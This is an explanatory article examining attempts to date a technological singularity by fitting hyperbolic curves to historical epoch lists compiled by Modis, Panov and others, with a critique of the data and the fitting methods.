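# Estimating the date of the technological singularity from lists of historical epochs

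## Background: singularities, epochs and two kinds of growth

The technological singularity is a supposed future time at which technological change becomes so fast that nobody living before it can foresee life after it. Most estimates of its date start from computers, but a small group of researchers starts from history. They list major turning points, such as the origin of life, the beginning of farming and the Industrial Revolution, and count the years between each one and the next. On their lists, the gaps shrink from hundreds of millions of years to a few decades, and one simple curve closely fits nearly all of them. They extend the curve to the year when the gaps would reach zero and call that year the singularity.

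Four people did most of this work. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author, made the singularity famous with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Theodore Modis forecast in Geneva in 2002 that change was about to stop accelerating, and he revisits that forecast in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*. He based it on a list of 28 turning points, which Kurzweil later plotted. Alexander Panov, a physicist in Moscow, drew up a list of 20 without knowing of Modis's. In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, Andrey Korotayev (2018) fitted the same kind of curve to both lists and got 2029 from Modis's and 2027 from Panov's.

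Different papers call the turning points canonical milestones, phase transitions or biospheric revolutions. Here, "epoch" means any of these. An epoch list is a dated series of epochs, and an interval is the number of years from one epoch to the next. The epoch rate is one divided by the interval, so an interval of 50 years means a rate of 0.02 epochs per year.

### Two meanings of "singularity"

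In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about ever faster progress, which seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race". In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could build a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science-fiction writer, quoted both men in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Like Good, he focused on superhuman intelligence, which he considered the essence of the singularity, and he wrote that von Neumann seemed to have been thinking only of ordinary progress. Vinge expected the singularity between 2005 and 2030, largely because computer hardware was steadily improving.

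Epoch lists are much more relevant to Ulam's idea, which concerns the pace of history as a whole, than to Good's, which concerns one invention and its consequences. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings of the term in the literature and judged that historical data on the rate of change probably cannot be used to support or dispute an intelligence explosion.

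A function f(t) has a mathematical singularity at a finite time t* if its value grows beyond every limit as t approaches t*. The simplest case is 1/x as x shrinks to zero. When researchers fit such a function to an epoch list, t* is the singularity date. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025) warn in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* that a model with fixed time steps may produce enormous values, but the value at every step is finite. The infinity appears only when the modeller replaces the steps with continuous time.

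Vinge borrowed the word "singularity" from mathematics by analogy. In the notes for his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, he described a singularity as a place where some regularity breaks down, and added that nothing need become infinite there. The philosopher Toby Ord takes a similar view in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity, and thinks most expect the formula to stop matching reality some time before t*. On that reading, a singularity date is the latest time by which the curve must fail, and the formula alone doesn't show what will replace it.

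### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it always takes the same time to double. In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the computer scientist Ed Felten gives the example of a bank account that earns one per cent interest a year. The balance doubles about every 70 years, whether it is ten dollars or ten million. It has no upper limit, but it is finite in any given year.

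Hyperbolic growth follows the formula C/(t* − t), where C is a constant and t* − t is the time left until t*. The value doubles whenever the time left halves, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The table compares exponential and hyperbolic growth from the same starting value, with a doubling time of 50 years for the exponential and t* at year 100 for the hyperbola.

| Year | Years left to t* | Exponential value | Hyperbolic value | Years to the next hyperbolic doubling |
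|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 1 | 50 |
| 50 | 50 | 2 | 2 | 25 |
| 75 | 25 | 2.8 | 4 | 12.5 |
| 87.5 | 12.5 | 3.4 | 8 | 6.25 |
| 93.75 | 6.25 | 3.7 | 16 | 3.1 |
| 99 | 1 | 3.9 | 100 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 4 | no finite value | – |

For the first 50 years, the curves are hard to tell apart with rough data. At year 25, for example, the exponential is at 1.41 and the hyperbola is at 1.33.

Exponential and hyperbolic growth differ in the strength of their feedback. The yearly increase is proportional to the quantity's size under exponential growth, and to the square of its size under hyperbolic growth. Ord writes the general case as dA/dt = kAʳ, where A is the growing quantity and k is a constant. Growth is exponential if r is exactly 1, and there is a singularity if r is greater than 1. He also shows that some growth lies between the two. If the increase is proportional to A multiplied by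 its own logarithm, A eventually overtakes every exponential but never reaches infinity, so there is no singularity date.

Felten doubts that the literal kind of singularity has any place in discussions of machine intelligence. It would require a doubling time that falls to zero, and he knows of no theoretical reason to expect one. He argues that almost nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. That last claim is too strong. ThatsMaths' *A Simple Growth Function* (2013) gives the example of world population, which took half as long to double each time during the second millennium. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had fitted a hyperbola to it in 1960. But population growth has since slowed, which rather supports Felten's wider point.

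The same arithmetic applies to epochs. Suppose they fall at years 0, 50, 75, 87.5 and so on, with each interval half the previous one. The sum of the intervals approaches 100 but never passes it, so an unlimited number of epochs would fit in before year 100. The epoch rate at each epoch is 2 divided by the years left until year 100, which is a hyperbola. Now suppose the intervals are 50, 25, 16.7, 12.5, 10 and so on, which is 50 divided by one, two, three, four, five and so on. These also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, the epoch rate rises only exponentially, and there is no singularity date. Shrinking intervals therefore yield a date only if they shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite. It takes a fair number of intervals to see whether they do, since the first two are the same in both cases.

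### Logarithmic scales and R²

Epoch lists cover such long stretches of time that recent epochs are too small to see on an ordinary graph. If a one-metre axis represented ten billion years, everything since the beginning of farming would take up about a thousandth of a millimetre. A logarithmic scale solves this by giving equal space to equal multiples, so the step from 10 years to 100 is as wide as the step from one billion to ten billion.

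Logarithmic scales also help to tell the two kinds of growth apart. If only the vertical axis is logarithmic, exponential growth makes a straight line and hyperbolic growth bends upwards. If both axes are logarithmic and the horizontal one shows the time left before t*, hyperbolic growth makes a straight line with a slope of −1, because the logarithm of C/(t* − t) is log C − log(t* − t). Korotayev used this log-log plot to show that Kurzweil, who calls the acceleration of history exponential, had published a hyperbola without noticing. However, anyone who draws this plot must first choose t* to calculate how much time was left at each epoch. The choice makes almost no difference for old epochs (Bellina and his co-authors count back from 2020 and still get a straight line), but it matters a great deal for the most recent ones.

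Researchers usually measure how well a line fits with R², the share of the variation in the data that the line accounts for. It equals 1 minus the sum of the points' squared distances from the line divided by the sum of their squared distances from their average. An R² of 0 means that the line accounts for none of the variation, and 1 means that every point lies on it. The University of Toronto teaching handout *R2, The Coefficient of Determination* gives two examples. The outdoor temperature when babies are six months old accounts for 49 per cent of the variation in the age at which they crawl. A straight line fitted to the concentration of CFC gases in the air between 1977 and 1990 has an R² of 0.996, but it is not the best model, because the points lie first above the line, then below it, then above it again.

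High R² values are even easier to get on logarithmic scales. If points are spread evenly over nine powers of ten, roughly the range of an epoch list that begins with the origin of life, and every point misses the line by a factor of two, R² is still about 0.99. A high R² for an epoch list therefore shows that the intervals shrink roughly in step with the time left, but any single interval could still have a large error, including the recent ones on which t* depends.

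### Henry Adams's calculation of 1909

The earliest known attempt to date the end of such a sequence is "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", an essay that the American historian Henry Adams finished on 1 January 1909. It appeared after his death in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (1919). The philosopher Eric Steinhart, in *Philosophy and the Singularity*, considers Adams probably the first writer to describe a technological singularity, and almost certainly the first to draw history as a curve approaching a vertical line.

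Adams took the word "phase" from physical chemistry, in which ice, water and steam are phases of one substance. He treated human thought as another such substance. For him, a phase of history ended when thought changed direction, not when it merely accelerated. He therefore passed over the change from many gods to one, which most historians would have listed, and chose the scientific revolution of Galileo, Bacon and Descartes. His Religious Phase ran from the first human thought to 1600, and his Mechanical Phase from 1600 to 1900. He expected an Electric Phase to follow, and then an Ethereal Phase of pure mathematics and metaphysics.

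To find a rule for the speed, he first tried gravity and compared thought to a comet falling towards the sun. The comet was too slow, because by his reckoning the power at society's disposal had grown a thousandfold between 1800 and 1900. He then turned to electricity and assumed a "law of squares", under which the average speed of each phase is the square of the speed before it, as in 6, 36, 1296. The length of each phase in years is the square root of the length of the previous one.

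| Phase | Mechanical Phase ends in 1900 | Mechanical Phase ends in 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Religious | 300² = 90,000 years, to 1600 | 400² = 160,000 years, to 1600 |
| Mechanical | 300 years, to 1900 | 400 years, to 2000 |
| Electric | √300, about 17.5 years, to 1917 | √400 = 20 years, to 2020 |
| Ethereal | √17.5, about 4 years, to 1921 | √20, about 4.5 years, to about 2025 |

In the first version, thought would reach "the limit of its possibilities" in 1921. For the second, Adams printed only the result, 2025; the steps in the table follow from his rule. He called the difference negligible, which is true of the length of the last phase, since that changes by half a year. But the final date moves by 104 years, a hundred of which come directly from moving one boundary. Adams also mentioned a case for ending the Mechanical Phase in 1870, when the dynamo came into use, but did not work out the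 result. Under his rule, the sequence would then end in about 1890, nearly twenty years before he wrote.

The rule has two further faults. First, its result depends on the unit of time. Measured in decades, 300 years is 30, whose square root is about 5.5, so the Electric Phase would last until 1955. Second, the phases never add up to a finite time, so the rule produces no mathematical singularity. Repeated square roots approach 1, so the Ethereal Phase would be followed by phases of about 2 years, 1.4 years and 1.2 years, and then by an endless series of phases a little over a year long. Adams reached a last date because he had run out of phases. A hyperbola has neither fault, since it gives the same t* in years or decades and its intervals add up to a finite time.

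Adams had little evidence, since he could date only one interval, the 300 years of the Mechanical Phase. He derived the 90,000 years from the rule, and his only check on that figure was that few anthropologists would accept less than 100,000 years for the age of human thought. He was also undecided about what would happen at the end, which might bring a long stationary period, such as John Stuart Mill had foreseen, or human control of "cosmic forces on a cosmic scale".

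### What would have to be true

Modern lists have twenty or more epochs, compared with Adams's four phases, and modern authors fit their curves by computer. As in 1909, the question about the method is what would have to be true for a list of past turning points to date a future one.

To date the singularity from a list of epochs, the epochs would have to be events of the same kind and of comparable weight, chosen by a rule that does not already assume acceleration. Adams's hesitation over monotheism shows how much a single inclusion can affect the estimate. The list would also have to be about as complete for the distant past as for the last few centuries. Sandberg doubts this, because more records survive from recent times and recent events look more dramatic to the people compiling the lists. The intervals between epochs would have to fit a curve with a finite limit closely enough to rule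 out curves without one. Whatever drives the acceleration would also have to keep working in the same way almost until t*, and nobody has data for that period yet.

Even then, we would need to know what the date refers to. Sandberg points out that the approach assumes a singularity that grows out of a large process already under way. If the singularity is instead the arrival of a machine of the kind Good described, and that depends on research budgets, chips and a few ideas in computer science, the interval between farming and writing may hold no information about when it will happen.

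## Compiling the list of epochs

Whoever compiles a list of epochs has to decide what counts as a turning point, whose timelines to trust, when to treat neighbouring events as one epoch, and where the list begins and ends. The compiler also has to give each epoch a single date, though archaeologists and geologists often offer only a range. All of these decisions change the intervals between epochs, which are the only data used to estimate the date of the singularity.

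### Modis's thirteen timelines

Modis began with 20 epochs from a brainstorming session with colleagues. Critics objected that the choice could be biased, so he looked for timelines by other people, partly by searching the internet for phrases like "major events in the history of". He kept twelve, the longest of which was the astronomer Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, with 47 entries. Others came from the American Museum of Natural History, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, two university websites and several books on cosmology and human origins. The Nobel Prize-winning biochemist Paul Boyer sent him a list privately. The thirteenth timeline, with 25 entries, was Modis's own.

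Few of these people had set out to rank turning points. According to Modis, only he and Boyer answered the question of which 25 events mattered most in the evolution of the universe. One timeline covers only primates and early humans, and ends with cave art. Two of the twelve come from the proceedings of a 1991 symposium in Los Angeles.

Sagan's calendar shows how much a timeline's format can affect the spacing of its epochs. It compresses the history of the universe into one year, so each second represents about 475 years. For the last five thousand years, Sagan listed something for nearly every second, with entries at 4,800, 4,300, 3,800, 3,400 and 2,900 years ago and so on to the present. These epochs are evenly spaced, so they don't accelerate. Modis reasonably attributed this to the calendar, but Sagan also had no trouble finding a significant event for each second.

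The sources often give different dates for the same event. Their dates for the control of fire range from 1.3 million to 230,000 years ago, and those for the appearance of *Homo sapiens* from 1.7 million to 100,000 years ago. One author dates the invention of writing to 40,000 years ago, while most of the others date it to 5,000 or 6,000 years ago. Modis himself assigned the exact years for Sagan's, Boyer's and the museum's entries.

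He combined the thirteen lists into one by putting all their dates into a histogram, a chart of how many dates fall into each span of time. He counted 302 dates, though the tables in his appendix contain only 283. The spans get wider further back in time, and he chose their widths so that each contained one cluster of dates. He used the peak of each cluster as the date of an epoch, which gave him 28 epochs, from the Big Bang to the internet.

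Merging events in this way produces dates that match no particular event. Modis's list puts the Cambrian explosion, the sudden spread of animal life, at 430 million years ago, although his sources put it between 500 and 570 million. He had grouped it with the first land plants, insects and reptiles, which came later. The list dates the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs to about 55 million years ago instead of 65 or 66 million. Modis acknowledges in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024) that clustering makes some events look "dated somewhat off".

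The widening buckets are a more serious worry. If each bucket is wider than the next by the same factor and yields one epoch, the epochs' ages and the intervals between them will both shrink by a roughly constant ratio, which is the pattern the curve is supposed to detect. For 28 epochs between 15.5 billion years ago and 5 years ago, the average ratio is 2.25. Modis says that he first saw the clusters on ordinary linear graphs with buckets of several sizes, which suggests that the widening buckets did not create them. But each bucket can produce only one epoch, however much happened in it. His timeline includes Christianity and gunpowder, for example, and neither became an epoch.

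The twelve outside timelines were meant to counter the charge of bias, but they can't do so for the twentieth century, which almost all of them omit. Modis took the epochs of 1950 (DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy) and 1995 (the internet and the human genome) from his own timeline alone. With only one date for each, he couldn't estimate an error from the spread of dates, so he "arbitrarily" gave them the average error of the other epochs. The last interval, the 45 years between these two epochs, therefore depends on his judgement alone, and it is one of the intervals that most affect the estimated singularity date.

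### The assumption of equal importance

An epoch rate makes sense only if the epochs carry similar weight. Otherwise it is like measuring traffic by counting bicycles and lorries together. Modis defined the importance of an epoch as the complexity it added, multiplied by the number of years before the next epoch. If all epochs are equally important, it follows that

complexity added = importance ÷ years until the next epoch.

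On Modis's list, the next epoch came 2,470 years after writing and the wheel, but only 45 years after DNA and the transistor. By this formula, DNA and the transistor therefore added 55 times as much complexity as writing and the wheel did. Nobody can check that figure, because Modis had no separate measure of complexity. He acknowledged this and quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who asks whether a cucumber is more complex than a Cadillac. Because the formula only restates the length of the interval, it can't be used to tell whether the transistor changed more than writing did.

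His case for equal importance rests on the 80/20 rule, which holds that a fifth of all events account for four fifths of the complexity. He argues that events drawn only from that top fifth must be of comparable importance. But the rule suggests that the biggest events differ from one another more than ordinary ones do. In the kind of distribution it describes, the same split holds within the top fifth, so 4 per cent of all events would account for 64 per cent of the complexity.

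Grouping several events into one epoch adds to the problem. Modis wrote that when events share a date, their importance adds up. His 1950 epoch combines DNA, the transistor, nuclear energy, the Second World War, the Cold War and Sputnik, yet it counts as one epoch, just as the first flowering plants do.

### Kurzweil's charts

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil charted three sets of epochs. One was the Modis list without the Big Bang, which left 27 epochs. Korotayev later fitted a curve to this set.

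For another chart, Kurzweil plotted 15 lists on the same graph without merging them. For each event, he calculated the time until the next event on the same list. The museum's list, for instance, goes straight from the pyramids, 4,600 years ago, to Columbus, 508 years ago, so the pyramids get an interval of 4,092 years. This method needs no buckets, but the length of an interval depends on how much the compiler left out. In this case, the museum left out Greece, Rome and the rise of Islam.

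Many of the dates in the fifteen lists were Modis's, so the lists provide less new evidence than fifteen independent lists would. For example, he calculated the 508 years for Columbus himself, counting back from 2000. Modis says that Kurzweil's charts present the data behind his 28 epochs in different ways.

Kurzweil compiled the remaining set, "Countdown to Singularity", separately. Korotayev found it slightly more convincing than the Modis list but did not fit a curve to it, because he considered its source "entirely obscure" and could not reconstruct the dates. However, a page on the book's website, *Chart Countdown to Singularity*, gives 29 references. The references for early life and human evolution are mostly research papers, many from *Science* and *Nature*. For the period since writing began, they are a database of cuneiform tablets, a popular book about wheels, a general science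 encyclopaedia and the Computer History Museum's timeline.

In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) complained that Kurzweil and his followers neglect precise definitions, careful checking of data and estimates of uncertainty. He also reported that the BBC science programme *Horizon* had considered covering the subject and found his own papers "too speculative".

### Panov's revolutions

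Panov looked for what he called phase transitions, or revolutions, of the biosphere. His descriptions, which Korotayev reprints, suggest a more definite criterion than Modis's: a new form replaces the dominant one. For example, oxygen poisons the microbes that cannot tolerate it, and organisms that can use it replace them. Most of the old amphibians die out, and reptiles take over the land. Later the dinosaurs die out, and mammals succeed them. Much later, farming replaces foraging.

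Five of Panov's first seven epochs are boundaries that geologists had already set: the beginnings of the Palaeozoic, Mesozoic and Cenozoic eras and of the Neogene and Quaternary periods. This choice is defensible because geologists drew many of these boundaries where the fossils change. The criterion is harder to recognise in his modern epochs. For the 1830s he cites mechanised industry and the telegraph, and for 1950 a shift to most people in industrial countries working with information or in services.

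Panov's list starts with the origin of life, 4 billion years ago, so it leaves out the cosmic events at the start of Modis's list. It ends in 1991 with the collapse of the Communist bloc and the spread of global information networks. That last epoch has no rate of its own, because nobody knows when the next one will come, and it serves only to end the interval that began in 1950. Panov included it in the Russian version of his article but not in the list he published in English.

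### The two lists side by side

The table shows both lists from about 40,000 years ago onward, with the dates Korotayev used. Where Panov gave a range, Korotayev used the midpoint.

| Modis's epoch | Years before 2000 | Panov's epoch | Panov's date | Middle of the range, in years before 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock art, early forms of writing | 35,800 | Upper Palaeolithic revolution | 40,000 years ago | 40,000 |
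| Techniques for starting fire | 19,200 | – | – | – |
| Invention of agriculture | 11,000 | Neolithic revolution | 12,000–9,000 years ago | 10,500 |
| Wheel, writing, early empires | 4,907 | Urban revolution | 4000–3000 BC | 5,500 |
| Democracy, city states, Buddha | 2,437 | Iron Age empires, Axial Age | 800–500 BC | 2,650 |
| Zero and decimals, fall of Rome, Muslim conquests | 1,440 | Beginning of the Middle Ages | AD 400–630 | 1,485 |
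| Renaissance, printing, scientific method | 539 | Beginning of the modern period, first industrial revolution | 1450–1550 | 500 |
| Industrial Revolution, French and American revolutions | 225 | Second industrial revolution (steam and electricity) | 1830–1840 | 165 |
| Modern physics, radio, cars, aeroplanes | 100 | – | – | – |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy, Second World War | 50 | Information revolution | 1950 | 50 |
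| Internet, human genome | 5 | Collapse of the Communist bloc, global information networks | 1991 | 9 |

The lists are very similar up to the Renaissance. Except for the techniques for starting fire, each epoch on one list has a counterpart on the other, and their dates are within 11 per cent of each other. The lists differ more after that. Panov has no epoch around 1900, and his industrial epoch comes 60 years after Modis's. For the 1990s, one compiler chose a technology and the other chose mainly a political collapse.

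The lists have much less in common in the distant past. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis lists ten epochs and Panov lists seven. Modis includes the first flowering plants, the first orangutans and the differentiation of human DNA, none of which are on Panov's list. Korotayev calls the correlation in this period "really weak". He found that only one epoch, the origin of life, has more or less the same name and date on both complete lists.

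He also compared the sources. Modis used 11 besides his own timeline, all in English. Panov's original Russian article cited 30, of which 18 were Russian works, nine Western works in Russian translation, and three in English. The two bibliographies had no items in common. When Panov published in English, also in 2005, he added nine references, including four articles from the *Britannica*, which Modis had also used. Korotayev therefore took Panov's dates from the Russian version.

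So neither man copied the other, but their lists aren't necessarily independent evidence. Students in Moscow and Geneva use different textbooks, but both learn that one age ended with the fall of Rome and another began with the printing press. Historians had settled on those divisions long before Panov and Modis compiled their lists. The Axial Age, for example, comes from the philosopher Karl Jaspers, who held that new kinds of thought arose in Greece, India and China at about the same time. Panov cited Jaspers directly, while Modis got the same epoch from Sagan, who had grouped Athens and the Buddha together.

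Korotayev's argument for independence is therefore strongest for the biological epochs, where the lists differ, and weakest for those from the first farmers to the Renaissance. The lists' agreement on this later period shows only that both compilers knew the standard outline of history, not that the outline divides time correctly.

### Dating the epochs

Replacing a date range with its midpoint hides the uncertainty in the date. Panov dates the Neolithic revolution to between 12,000 and 9,000 years ago and the urban revolution to between 6,000 and 5,000 years ago, so the interval between them could be anywhere from 3,000 to 7,000 years. The midpoints give an interval of 5,000 years, which the fit treats as exact.

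Sometimes an epoch contains two events with different dates. Panov dates the "beginning of the Quaternary" to 4.4 million years ago, which fits the early human ancestors he mentions under that heading, but geologists now date the start of the Quaternary to 2.58 million years ago. He dates his next epoch, the first stone tools, to 1.8 million years ago. The interval between the two epochs is 2.6 million years with the ancestors' date and under 0.8 million with the geologists' date, so the choice of date changes the epoch rate at that point more than threefold.

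A popular version of Modis's list from 2003 dates agriculture to 19,200 years ago. Korotayev considers this a misprint and uses 11,000, assigning 19,200 to techniques for starting fire. But Modis gave 19,200 for agriculture again in 2024, and the figure plausibly comes from Sagan's calendar, which in Modis's data puts agriculture 19,000 years ago. The 11,000 looks like an average of 12,000, the date of Sagan's first cities, and 10,000, Modis's own date for both farming and fire-starting. The confusion shows how loosely the dates are tied to the events, but it doesn't affect the curve, because both dates stay on the list and only their labels are swapped.

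Modis stated that he counted "years ago" from 2000. Korotayev suspects that some of the dates come from a draft made a few years earlier, because he can't otherwise explain figures like 4,907, 2,437 and 539. Averaging may also be the simpler explanation here. Sagan dates Athens and the Buddha to 2,400 years ago and Modis dates them to 2,500, so the mean is 2,450, which is close to 2,437.

An error of a few years matters for the internet but not for a Bronze Age epoch. Bellina and colleagues reprint the numbers of years in the Modis list unchanged but count them back from 2020 instead of 2000, which moves the internet from 1995 to 2015 and the transistor's epoch from 1950 to 1970. Shifting a whole list by 20 years leaves every interval unchanged and moves the singularity date by 20 years, so the 2058 they get from the Modis list should be about 2038. They converted Panov's dates correctly.

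Accepted dates also change as research goes on. Modis (2026) published a new list of 14 human epochs in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* and revised nearly every date.

| Epoch | Years before 2000, old list | Years before 2000, 2026 list |
|---|---|---|
| Domestication of fire | 325,000 | 700,000 |
| *Homo sapiens* | 555,000 | 300,000 |
| Earliest burials | 105,700 | 100,000 |
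| Rock art | 35,800 | 40,000 |
| Agriculture | 11,000 or 19,200 | 10,070 |
| Wheel and writing | 4,907 | 5,450 |
| Renaissance, printing | 539 | 487 |
| Industrial Revolution | 225 | 200 |

In Modis's revised list, the domestication of fire comes before *Homo sapiens* instead of after it, and the interval that follows it has grown from 125,000 years to 400,000. Modis also dropped the differentiation of human DNA and the techniques for starting fire, and added artificial intelligence, together with big data and social media, at 2023. The estimated age of *Homo sapiens* had already changed once between his two lists, since one of Kurzweil's references is a 2003 announcement that 160,000-year-old fossils from Ethiopia were the first of the species. Dates for the oldest epochs also differ between sources. Modis's original list has plate tectonics becoming established about 2 billion years ago,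 whereas the University of Southampton's *Timeline of the Human Condition* puts it at least 3.35 billion years ago.

A small error in a recent epoch affects the estimated singularity date more than these large changes to old ones. Modis dates the sequencing of the human genome to 1995, but scientists announced the first working draft in 2000. With that date, the last three epochs would be 1900, 1950 and 2000, so the final interval would be no shorter than the one before it.

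### Asteroids, empires and transistors

Even with perfect dates, the lists would mix very different things: an asteroid impact, the first apes, the fall of an empire, a number system and an electronic component. Species change through mutation and selection over many generations, while a state can collapse in a few years, so the time between two such events has no obvious meaning. Korotayev writes that most historians have doubts when they see these lists, and that he had serious doubts too. He still has "lots of complaints" about how both compilers described, selected and dated their epochs.

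The lists also narrow in subject. The early epochs concern all life on Earth, the middle ones the apes and then a single branch of them, and many of the later ones Europe and its neighbours. A list centred on orangutans might have different turning points for the last 16 million years. Modis concedes that his universe is "anthropic", seen from the human point of view, but replies that in a way this is the only view that counts. That is a reasonable basis for a history of humanity, but a less convincing one for a law that is supposed to have operated since long before humans existed.

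Modis has a more practical answer to the objection that his list mixes galaxies with the internet. He says that the curves he fits hardly change if the first two epochs are dropped, and would not change much if everything before humans were dropped. This shows that the result does not depend much on the cosmic epochs. It does not show that the remaining epochs are comparable, and his human epochs still range from burial customs to nuclear energy. In 2026 Modis defended them as "broadly comparable in civilizational weight", on the ground that he had picked each one for having reshaped what came after, but this only restates his rule for choosing them.

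A finding in Modis's original paper supports the critics. He saw seven separate processes in his data, which he called cosmic, geological, hominization, *Homo sapiens*, modern human, civilization and scientific. Epochs crowd together during each process and are then fairly evenly spaced until the next one begins. From about 800 million to 20 million years ago, for example, major events such as the first amphibians, dinosaurs and flowering plants occurred at a roughly constant rate. Modis drew the seven curves by eye because there were too few points to fit, so this is only suggestive. But if he is right, much of the acceleration comes from shifts to faster kinds of process, which a single smooth curve doesn't show.

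In Bellina and colleagues' model, new things arise from combinations of existing ones, whether genes or tools, so the same mathematics applies to both and one curve might cover all the epochs. They assume the model applies to the epoch lists because they know of no specific mechanism behind these transitions, so using it is not evidence that the epochs belong together.

Korotayev replies that he began to take the lists seriously only when he found that two compilers with different sources had produced data that fit almost the same hyperbola. This agreement is evidence against random errors in selection and dating, which should have made the two curves differ. It does not rule out errors that both compilers share, and both relied on the same outline of human history.

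## Turning the list into a curve and a date

To turn a list of epochs into a date, a researcher fits a formula to the intervals between them and finds the year, t*, in which the formula becomes infinite. Several researchers have done this for the Modis and Panov lists. They all assume that the intervals shrink roughly in proportion to the time left before t*, but they measure the error of the fit differently. For Panov's list, the choice of method alone moves the date by more than twenty years.

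### Korotayev's regression

Korotayev converts the interval between each epoch and the next into a rate. On the Modis list, the Industrial Revolution falls in 1775 and the next epoch (modern physics, cars and aeroplanes) in 1900, so the interval is 125 years. He divides one by 125 to get an epoch rate of 0.008 per year, and assigns it to 1775, the start of the interval. The last epoch, the internet, has no interval after it, so the 27 epochs give 26 rates.

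He took the idea of inverting the intervals from Panov. Kurzweil had plotted the intervals as "time to next event". Inverting them puts the data in the same form as the hyperbola C/(t* − t), so anyone can compare the two directly. The inversion adds no information, since on a logarithmic scale the graph of the rates is the graph of the intervals turned upside down.

The formula Korotayev fits is slightly more general than a hyperbola:

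y = C/(t* − t)^β

Here y is the epoch rate in year t, and β is an exponent. If β is 1, the formula is a hyperbola. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log y = log C − β log(t* − t),

which is a straight line on a log-log plot. If t* were known, ordinary linear regression would give C and β at once. It finds the line with the smallest squared error, which is the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. Since t* is unknown, the researcher has to search for it:

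1. Choose a trial t* later than the last epoch.
2. Calculate how many years were left until the trial t* at the start of each interval.
3. Fit the line and note its squared error.
4. Repeat with other trial dates and keep the one with the smallest error.

The distances are differences between logarithms, so only proportional errors matter. An error of a factor of two counts the same for an interval of two billion years as for one of fifty years.

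For the Modis list, Korotayev found a t* of 2029, with C = 2.054, an exponent of 1.003 and an R² of 0.9989. For the Panov list, he found 2027, with C = 1.886, an exponent of 1.01 and an R² of 0.9991. He considered both exponents close enough to 1 to drop, which leaves

y = 2.054/(2029 − t) for the Modis list and y = 1.886/(2027 − t) for the Panov list.

He gave the same two dates again in a book chapter, Korotayev (2020), *The Twenty-First-Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*.

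The table compares the last seven intervals on the Modis list with those from the simplified formula, which divides the number of years left by 2.054 to get each interval.

| Epoch at the start of the interval | Years left until 2029 | Epoch rate per year | Actual interval (years) | Interval from the formula (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel, writing, early empires | 4,936 | 0.0004 | 2,470 | 2,403 |
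| Democracy, city states, Buddha | 2,466 | 0.0010 | 997 | 1,201 |
| Zero and decimals, fall of Rome | 1,469 | 0.0011 | 901 | 715 |
| Renaissance, printing | 568 | 0.0032 | 314 | 277 |
| Industrial Revolution | 254 | 0.0080 | 125 | 124 |
| Modern physics, cars, aeroplanes | 129 | 0.0200 | 50 | 63 |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 79 | 0.0222 | 45 | 38 |

Over the whole list, the formula is typically off by about a fifth of the interval. The largest errors are in much older intervals. The formula gives 102 million years between the first mammals and the first flowering plants, compared with 71 million in the list. It gives 1.1 million years between the first stone tools and *Homo sapiens*, compared with 1.6 million in the list.

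Korotayev explains the formula by rounding C to 2. This gives a rate of one epoch per century 200 years before 2029, one per millennium 2,000 years before, and one per billion years 2 billion years before. The rate rises tenfold each time the remaining time falls to a tenth.

The squared error rises slowly on either side of 2029. With Modis's printed dates, a trial t* of 2010 or 2060 raises the error by only about a tenth and lowers R² from 0.9989 to 0.9988, so a high R² does little to determine the date.

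Dropping the exponents also introduces an error, because the best value of C depends on β. Four billion raised to the power 0.01 is 1.25, so changing an exponent of 1.01 to 1 without adjusting C overstates the rate at the origin of life by a quarter compared with the curve Korotayev fitted. If β is fixed at 1 before C is fitted and t* is left unchanged, the best value of C is about 1.97 for the Modis list and 1.67 for the Panov list.

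### Why the exponent is close to 1

Korotayev was most impressed that both exponents were so close to 1, not that the two dates were only two years apart. He had not expected the two equations to be so similar.

However, almost any list of this kind would give an exponent near 1. The interval after an epoch is always shorter than the time left before t*, because the next epoch also comes before t*, so the epoch rate multiplied by the time left is always greater than 1. This product becomes large only where the compiler has packed epochs tightly, and on the Modis list it stays between 1.3 and 3.0. A steady drift from 1.5 for the oldest epoch to 3 for the newest would change the exponent by only about 0.04, because the time left covers eight powers of ten.

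Sergei Tsirel of the St Petersburg Mining Institute tested this in *Big History и Singularity как метафоры, гипотезы и прогноз* ("Big History and the Singularity as metaphors, hypotheses and a forecast", 2020) by generating lists of random dates whose intervals shrank very unevenly. The ratio between neighbouring intervals ranged from 1.45 to 10.25 on one list and from 1.26 to 13.86 on another, but neither the exponent nor the quality of the fit changed noticeably. On a third list, some intervals were longer than the ones before them. The exponent was still very close to 1, and the fit was only slightly worse.

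Tsirel got a different exponent, 1.15, from a list on which the shortening factor fell substantially towards the present, so the exponent can reveal a strong trend in how the intervals shrink. But intervals that shrink irregularly can also give an exponent of 1.00 or 1.01, so such a value is weaker evidence for a law of history than Korotayev took it to be.

### From the epoch rate to the number of epochs

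Differentiating y = C/(t* − t) gives

dy/dt = C/(t* − t)².

Since y² is C²/(t* − t)², the right-hand side equals y² divided by C, and so

dy/dt = y²/C.

The epoch rate grows hyperbolically, so the speed at which it rises is proportional to its square. With C rounded to 2 and t* at 2029, the rate in 1829 is 0.01 epochs per year and is rising by 0.00005 a year. By 1929 the rate has doubled to 0.02 and is rising four times as fast, by 0.0002 a year.

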